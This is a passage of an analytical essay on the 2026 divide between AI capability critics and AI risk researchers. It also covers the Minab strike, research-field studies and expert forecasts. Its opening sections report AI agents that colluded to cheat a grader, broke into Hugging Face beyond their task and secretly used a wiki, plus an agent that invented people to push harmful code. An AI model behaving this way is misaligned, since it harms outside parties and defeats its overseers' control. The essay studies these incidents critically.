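Two people told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that the edits stopped abruptly after visitors with ties to OpenAI looked at the site. The agents had used it for about two months by then, so someone at the company may have known by July. OpenAI has not said when it found out.

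After the story became public, OpenAI called the episode misalignment, said it resembled cases it had already disclosed, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. No US law required OpenAI to report the episode to anyone. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites that agents had used in the same way.

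### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Headlines called these agents "rogue". In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects that the word describes software as if it were a person, which attracts readers but hides important issues. Moody still finds the incidents worrying, and concedes that it is hard to find other words for the agents that sacrificed their own tasks for the group.

The word "rogue" affects who gets the blame. A bank that complains of a "rogue trader" implies that its supervision was sound and that one employee betrayed it. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's agents first worked as intended and then changed. OpenAI trained them and ran them on its own computers, in a test it had set up.

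But dropping the word does not explain what the agents did. Some failures are simple malfunctions. TechCentral.ie describes two agents in another study that were told to relay messages to each other and got stuck in a loop for at least nine days, starting background programs that never ended. The agents in the Hugging Face case, by contrast, abandoned methods that failed and tried others that led to the same result, so they had an aim in the sense that a chess program has one.

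In *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, Salvaggio (2026) calls this "the year of rogue AI that wasn't" and accuses AI companies of raising their valuations with stories of a product that could destroy all life. He quotes the writer Arundhati Roy, who asks why Gebru's specific accusations worried powerful people more than predictions of extinction do. Roy suspects the predictions make the product seem more exciting.

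The wiki case seems to count against this, since OpenAI kept quiet about a story that made its agents look formidable. Roy's distinction could explain the silence: a vague future danger may make a product look impressive, while a documented failure leads to awkward questions from Congress. But an argument about what companies gain from publicity cannot show that the agents' behaviour was harmless.

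### A faulty test or a misdirected goal

Capability critics can point to a badly designed test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a hard task as any other. Some tasks were impossible because the named weakness could not be exploited. Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people fear advanced AI, commented under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* that impossible tasks are a well-known way to make agents cheat, and one reader wanted the benchmark withdrawn immediately.

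OpenAI's supervision was also poor. It ran the agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, and its monitoring did not alert the researchers in charge of the test. On July 17, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. On this reading, a company told programs to hack, gave some of them an exercise with no solution, and isolated and supervised them poorly.

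Risk researchers can accept all of that and reply that poor security explains how the agents were able to attack, but not why they did. In the reasoning they wrote before acting, agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task, then joined it because they thought it would help the group cheat. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. According to Platformer, the investigators found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person, and none did.

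A capability critic may deny that such text shows any understanding of ethics. If the critic is right, a written rule is an even weaker safeguard, because an agent can repeat the rule and still break it.

The agents' concern with a grader that OpenAI had never switched on also fits the theory that training on scores can produce a system that pursues the score instead of the intended task. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the findings for Redwood Research, reports that other agents joined the attack to get infrastructure the group could share. This is a small example of different goals leading to the same search for resources.

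The wiki case makes it harder to blame the failures on one faulty benchmark. It began weeks earlier, and Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that it suggests such behaviour may not be confined to hacking tests. Moody describes another case, in which an agent invented several people to persuade a real volunteer to accept harmful code during a model test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Still, all three incidents happened while companies or officials were training or testing models, often with weaker safeguards than the versions customers use.

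The evidence does not support the most alarming interpretation either. The investigators found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic grader and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Cotra, whom Moody quotes, says that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Nobody can measure that distance, and a takeover would require agents to pursue much larger aims than passing a test.

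Maurice Chiodo, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, drew a more modest lesson when he told Reuters that the greatest threat may be "vast colluding swarms of semi-intelligent AI". The Hugging Face agents fit that description. They were wrong about how OpenAI would grade their work, and they looked for a general way to fool the grader but never found one. They still broke into a real company.

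To help decide between the two readings, researchers could give the same model only solvable tasks, and then impossible tasks unrelated to hacking. If the bad behaviour disappeared in the first test and did not return in the second, ExploitGym would be the main cause. If it returned, the tendency would be more general. The investigators could not run this experiment on the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded studying how the behaviour arose in training.

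### Responsibility under both readings

Both readings make OpenAI responsible. A farmer whose dog kills a neighbour's sheep is responsible whether the fence was rotten or the dog habitually chased sheep, but the rotten fence is harder to excuse if the farmer knew about the habit. In its own report, OpenAI calls the fight against reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by a method its developers did not intend, "a constant effort", and admits that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. The risk researchers' reading therefore makes OpenAI look worse, because it means the company ran a system with a known tendency and did not watch it closely enough.

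The two readings differ more over how to fix the problem. If the cause was bad engineering, OpenAI should isolate its tests properly, monitor them and remove the impossible tasks. It says it has strengthened isolation and monitoring. If the agents were pursuing a goal beyond the limits set for them, those repairs are still necessary, but a more capable model may look for a way around the limits that nobody has blocked.

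Either way, outsiders need to know what happened. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that dozens of properly independent people should investigate such incidents for as long as they need. He pointed out that METR's access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. A critic who doubts AI's capabilities and distrusts AI companies could make the same demand.

### The school in Minab

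On February 28, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts are somewhat higher. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps officers plan strikes.

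Reporters have found several causes. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, American officers had used outdated data for a building that was once part of the base next door. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note because the military's systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review listed over-reliance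 on Palantir's system among the preventable failures.

These accounts do not fully agree. CNN's sources said that the military's targeting platform contained the warnings. Trusting software too much and ignoring its alerts are different mistakes, though people in a hurry could make both. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems used in the war largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people.

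If over-reliance did contribute, the software didn't need advanced abilities to do harm. Suppose 1% of the records in a target database are out of date. Officers who prepare 20 targets a day would choose a wrong one about every five days. With software that lets them prepare 1,000 a day, they would choose about ten wrong ones a day. Spending an hour checking each of those 1,000 targets would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that deadly mistakes often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such mistakes.

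The military made such mistakes before it had AI. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one of which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats using outdated intelligence as itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. Salvaggio quotes Kevin Baker's complaint that the phrase "AI error" makes the killings sound like something "a better algorithm or better guardrails could have prevented". Like "rogue", the phrase draws attention away from the people who decided how to use the system.

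The role of language models is also unclear. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude was apparently not decisive in choosing this one. By November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell how much Maven contributed to the mistake, or whether officers working more slowly would have noticed that the building was a school.

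## Why the two groups seldom work together

The failures of 2026 gave both groups a reason to demand independent investigations of AI companies, but they rarely work together even when they want the same thing. Two studies have measured a similar gap between AI ethics and AI safety. These fields are an imperfect stand-in for capability critics and risk researchers, since many ethics scholars do not think AI is weak. But both fields publish papers, so researchers can measure the gap between them.

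### Two counts of research papers

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found that 83.1% of co-author links among AI safety and AI ethics researchers stayed within one field. If two fields of equal size chose co-authors at random, about half would. Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, and sorted them using lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They included only researchers with at least two of these papers, and linked any two who had written one together.

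That number makes the fields look more separate than they are. In the network, 51% of authors had used terms from both lists somewhere in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also did not compare this gap with the gap between two other specialisms. Researchers mostly write papers with colleagues from their own laboratory, so machine translation experts and robotics experts might look just as far apart.

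Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. (The abstract says 5% of papers, but the results give the figure for authors.) This is weak evidence of separation, because a few prolific people connect everyone else in most sciences, and the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random. Distances between authors are a better sign, and they show a real but modest gap. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five co-authors of each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

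Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They had a language model score each paper on how directly it discussed the other field's views and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Classifying each score as high or low gives four modes of engagement.

| Mode | What the paper does | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
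|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Discusses the other field in order to reject its approach | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Disengagement | Neither discusses the other field in any depth nor uses its ideas | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Puts the other field's concerns beside its own without discussing its views | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Discusses disagreements and builds something that serves both fields | 1.2% | 2.1% |

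Almost all the papers (95.4%) do not engage with the other field, and only 59 attempt critical bridging. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Some, such as the paper by Raji and colleagues, call fears of losing control of AI premature. Others say that talk of future threats hides present harm.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields. But their scores are based only on what is in each paper, so they can't show whether an omission was a refusal. Someone writing about how to protect a model from tampered training data has no particular reason to mention biased hiring software, so leaving it out isn't hostile.

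The classification is also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, the human raters' agreement with the model was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found it persuasive, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures are not an independent check. The raters also checked only about 100 of the roughly 3,370 papers in the disengaged group. If 2% of that group belonged elsewhere, that would be about 67 papers, more than the whole critical bridging group.

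The 163 papers in the three rarer modes suggest that the two fields have a lot to discuss. In each field, about three-quarters of these papers deal with what safety tests can and cannot establish. A second language model recorded each paper's position on particular risks and remedies, and only 1.4% of those positions were outright rejections. Nobody independently checked this part of the analysis.

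### Different training and different evidence

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mostly through a conference that welcomes both fields. Engineers, social scientists and governance specialists largely agreed about which risks were serious. All three groups rated human extinction as a high risk, and biased decisions too, with similar ratings across the groups. People who go to such a conference probably get on with the other field better than most, but the result shows that researchers can agree about the risks and still work apart.

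They disagreed more about evidence. The technical researchers collaborated least with other disciplines and valued studies of human subjects less than the social scientists did. One technical researcher suspected that interview evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers. A social scientist complained about the field's "obsession with scaling" and said that "you can still learn a lot from 10 people". Cost also matters: one participant gave up a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant, while another estimated that a typical computational paper costs under $1,000.

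The two fields also study different kinds of harm. Ethics scholars can interview people who have been harmed, such as someone who lost a benefit because of a faulty program. Safety researchers study harms that have not happened, such as an AI takeover, so they have to rely on experiments with present models and on arguments about later ones. This can look like speculation to someone trained to start from the people harmed, but safety researchers aim to act before there are victims.

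They also publish in different places. AI ethics has its own peer-reviewed conferences, but AI safety has no equivalent. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many safety researchers post their work online because even a fast conference takes about three months, which feels very long to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Some publish first on LessWrong. A related site, the Alignment Forum, admits people only after they have earned existing members' trust, even if they work on alignment for a living. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

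### Money, allies and moral priorities

Much of the money for AI safety outside the companies comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. The movement began with causes such as malaria nets, but it took up the risk of extinction from AI early, when few other donors were interested, so it now dominates the field's funding. Transformer reports that one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024.

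The movement also supplied much of the field's culture. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues trace how the movement's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their worry that close networks and shared jargon could lead everyone to think alike. According to Transformer, safety researchers in the San Francisco area often share offices, homes and relationships with one another and with employees of the companies they study.

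Effective altruists often compare causes by expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of saving 8 billion people counts as 80 million lives, which outweighs almost any present harm. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post, describes a researcher who was fairly sure companies would solve alignment anyway. Others kept telling the researcher to carry on for the sake of the last 1%. The post objects that people should notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important.

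Many ethics scholars reject this way of choosing because nobody can measure the 1%, and because people who are suffering now deserve help however the comparison turns out. This is the moral side of the distraction argument, the claim that concern about existential risk takes attention and money away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result deferred justice, because marginalised people must wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger. They also describe engineers' complaint that ethics scholars ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what anyone should change in a model.

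The critics also have different allies. Civil-rights groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union have campaigned against police use of face recognition, a subject on which Buolamwini and Gebru did some of the best-known research. The newsletter of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 covers labour disputes, including a 24-hour strike in April 2026 by newsroom workers at ProPublica, whose managers would not rule out layoffs because of AI. In the KQED interview, Hanna said hype puts pressure on working people, who hear that everyone else will outpace them if they do not use AI. Research on controlling superintelligence is of little use to a union bargaining over this year's layoffs.

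The groups have also treated AI companies differently. *What just happened?*, an essay by an insider, says that people who work on alignment hardly criticised the companies until recently. After their departures from Google, Gebru and Mitchell had little reason to be patient with that approach.

Even the name "AI safety" is in dispute. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI. Research on biased hiring software would then qualify, but they argue that the field's researchers and organisations often talk as though its scope were narrower. The definition matters to anyone applying for a grant in "AI safety". One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that even at the conference for both fields, "the safety groups have money and presence".

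It is harder to show that this money came at the expense of ethics research, since a donor who gives to AI safety because of effective altruism might otherwise have bought malaria nets. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says that money and competition contribute to the divide but that blaming them alone would be simplistic.

### Warnings as marketing, distraction or a bid for control

Each group also questions the other's motives. In May 2026, Bender dismissed AI companies' warnings as "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On this view, a company that asks whether its product will destroy humanity distracts from the environmental damage and exploited labour it is already responsible for.

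A slightly different charge is that AI companies use frightening stories as marketing, because a frightening product sounds like a powerful one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and help that people had given it. Companies publish such reports voluntarily, and the article calls the stories the best advertising money can't buy. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the practice "doom trolling" and tells the companies to explain what their products are for, as other firms do.

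In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) uses a joke about drones to argue that fears of an AI catastrophe are a distraction. The joke describes a country that ignores aviation engineers and spends its safety budget on bloggers who fear that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

A third charge, popular on the political right, is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. The conservative journalist Mollie Hemingway says fear of AI is a way to keep control and "keep anybody else out for decades to come" (LaChance, 2026, *Mollie Hemingway*). *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Fear could have these effects even if everyone who feels it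 is honest.

### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, calls all of these stories clearly false and gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

His first point is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented work at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also cites people who left AI companies despite the financial risk or loss. Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

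This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the worry. It does not quite show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because the survey figures he gives do not compare academics with company staff. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

Alexander's second reason is that some company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Amodei was not working in the technology industry in October 2013, when he took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligence. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried publicly about an arms race between AI developers and hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed that they form a coalition to avoid one. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?"

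The history makes it very unlikely that Amodei adopted his fears to sell Claude. But it is evidence only about Amodei, and Brockman's part in it shows that the leaders of these companies did not all have the same priorities. A company can also use its founder's sincere belief commercially, for example by choosing when to repeat it.

Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This argument is strongest against the charge that the warnings are marketing. A business that wants software for its accounts has little reason to prefer a supplier who says the software may kill everyone. Transformer's reporting also supports Alexander. Former OpenAI employees described a large team that searched research papers for anything unflattering, and one said there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. A company that advertised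 through fear would be unlikely to do this.

Regulatory capture could make business sense, though. A safety rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $50 billion, but half from a start-up with $100 million. One way to test this charge is to look at which rules the companies request. In September 2026, Amodei asked the leading companies to give outside evaluators access like an employee's and to agree on limits to the pace of progress, which would restrict Anthropic too. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls his proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no real sign that Anthropic is slowing down. If that is right, Amodei's sincerity is open to question, but such weak proposals would also do little to keep rivals out.

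### Sincere people who may be wrong

David Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, rejects both the warnings of AI catastrophe and the theory that they are deliberate hype. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says that the insiders believe their warnings, but that this gives nobody else a reason to believe them. He thinks hype is a by-product of the warnings. He says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement that grew up online around trying to think more clearly, and that its members have talked one another into extreme conclusions.

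Karpf's distinction between sincerity and accuracy is useful, and the close social ties that Transformer describes partly support it. But he exaggerates how closed the group is. Hinton and Bengio did not get their reputations from an internet forum, and it is unlikely that half of the researchers in Alexander's survey are Rationalists.

Karpf also says that these insiders want the industry, not the government, to control AI. That is too sweeping, since Amodei has called for government regulation. Karpf himself prefers to slow the industry by opposing new data centres. He would therefore welcome much of what risk researchers want, but he warns other critics against treating them as knowledgeable allies.

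### Industry backing for attacks on risk researchers

Risk researchers can make an accusation about money too. After Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention, many Twitter accounts began to attack AI safety groups as a cult, left-wing activists or a front for large companies. Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 of these posts for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article for the newsletter Model Republic, and sorted them into nine lines of attack. All nine became much more common straight after the resignation.

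Johnston found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading The Future, an industry-backed political group. Others had no known ties to the industry, and a few left-wing commentators joined in because they considered the fears hype.

Johnston searched for posts that fitted the campaign, so his figures don't measure what share of all criticism comes from people with industry ties. Similar messages after a big news story do not prove coordination either. He also concedes that AI safety groups have plenty of money and deserve scepticism too. Still, the evidence counts against the view that the industry as a whole profits from talk of extinction, because part of the industry is working hard to discredit such talk.

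Most of the accounts Johnston names are not capability critics. Andreessen and Bender can both call AI safety a corporate scheme, but the fact that Andreessen's firm pays to spread that message is not evidence of why Bender believes it.

### The charge of denial

Risk researchers and AI enthusiasts sometimes accuse capability critics of denying the obvious. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give the phrase "AI capability deniers" as an example of how people dismiss AI ethics as a whole. The label is unfair to the many ethics scholars who never called AI weak.

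The charge of denial has more force against particular critics, such as Zitron, who kept insisting that models had not improved. Critics with a large audience may find it hard to change their minds, because their readers came for the scepticism. But the evidence about the models shows that Zitron was wrong, and calling him a denier only adds a guess about his psychology. The charge doesn't fit Narayanan and Kapoor, because they accept that models are improving.

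Risk researchers can also have trouble changing their minds. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on scheming AI with the ape-language experiments of about 50 years ago. Researchers in those experiments hoped to find language and read too much into what the animals did. The paper warns that a small, close-knit group of people who expect AI to go rogue may make the same mistake. It takes the danger seriously and calls for better experiments.

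### When a motive counts as evidence

A motive matters most when people have to take a speaker's word for something. Bayes' rule shows by how much a warning should change someone's mind:

*odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not)*

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers here are invented.

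| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Reader's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would warn either way | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A company that gains from warnings | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| An employee who loses money by speaking | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| A sincere employee whose friends all share the fear | 50% | 40% | 12% |

The first row shows that proving a motive can, at most, make the warning worthless as evidence and return the reader to the original 10%. It does not push the figure lower, because a company's willingness to warn about anything does not show that the danger is unreal. The last row illustrates Karpf's point that a warning from a sincere person who would have come to believe in the danger whether or not it was real is hardly more informative than one from a salesman.

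If other people can check a claim, they should check it and ignore the motive. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but that interest stopped mattering once independent mathematicians confirmed the proof. Suspicion is much more reasonable when a company controls the evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's assessment, or leaves out something important, as OpenAI did in its story about GPT-4.

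Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve extra weight. Transformer's article about the narrow circle around AI safety criticised Coefficient Giving, the publication's main funder, which makes the criticism more credible than the same words from Andreessen Horowitz would be.

Motives are most useful for judging promises. The motives of Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, greatly affect whether their companies will slow down when a rival is catching up, but not whether a future AI system would seize power. Karpf expects them to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient. Many risk researchers fear the same, so they want rules that someone outside the companies can enforce.

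## How the dispute affects forecasts and public opinion

The two sides' distrust of each other makes it hard to know whether they would still disagree after a long and patient argument. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023, in a study published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who thought it a serious possibility, and had them argue for eight weeks. At the end they were nearly as far apart as at the start.

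### Eight weeks of argument

Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by other effective altruists or by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

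The institute defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than many writers do. Its definition required that humanity die out or spend at least a million years with either a population below one million or a tiny economy, so a permanent dictatorship would not count.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
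| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the concerned group's small shift had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

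Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disagreement about whether AI will become very capable does not explain it either, because the two groups gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100, even though their starting estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of 250. These sceptics were therefore not capability critics. A capability critic who came to believe in powerful AI might join them and still think extinction very unlikely.

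The groups did disagree about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different starting assumptions lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

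The institute asked both groups to look for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers could change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

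An example from the study shows why a good question can change so little. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that some worrying event will happen. If it happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if not, it falls to 0.41%. The average has to equal the starting estimate:

*0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%*

The event would more than triple this sceptic's estimate but still leave it far below 20%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were even weaker cruxes, although people argue about them constantly.

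Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed strongly can't show how most experts would react to such a debate. The result is also less bleak than it looks, because people who never agree on a probability may still agree on what to do about it. Some of the sceptics thought their own low numbers were alarming, and one wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying.

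### The institute's later forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked some forecasts from a larger tournament it had held in 2022, with 169 participants. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI progress had surprised superforecasters even more than it surprised specialists. But across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Sceptics therefore can't claim that less worried forecasters are more accurate. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't show whether the people who forecast AI more accurately were more worried.

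Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Among other things, it asks them to place AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap between the two groups.

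In spring 2026 the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact would be like electricity's, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use for a normal technology. They gave the same chance to the two higher levels of impact combined. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every profession, for no more than five times what the people would cost.

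In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of the people alive. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

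| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts think fast progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely this century. They said fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The slow scenario stops in 2030, and AI could improve a great deal in the following 70 years, so the 2% estimate for that scenario does not mean they consider weak AI dangerous.

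Experts and superforecasters were much less divided about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Infrastructure errors are the kind of failure that capability critics warn about. The 2026 questions differ from the one in the 2023 study, so the answers don't show whether the sceptics' 0.12% would be higher today.

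### What AI researchers say

The best-known figures on expert opinion come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey.

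Other researchers in the same survey were asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, and their date for even odds was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. The difference of 69 years suggests many respondents had no settled forecast and produced one in reaction to the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It adds that these surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what AI can do.

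Scott Alexander used the next survey, which AI Impacts conducted in 2024, to show that academics worry too. The group's own summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was at least 10%. The 2023 survey asked the question in several versions, and one already had a median of 10%, but people often quote 5% as the 2023 figure, which can make the risk seem to have doubled in a year.

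The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for the 2025 report of its presidential panel on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result supports Marcus's view of language models, but it is not a forecast that AGI is far away, and the respondents answered before the proofs of 2026.

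*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. Some people saw future AI as a tool that its owners can always switch off, while others saw it as an agent that might resist.

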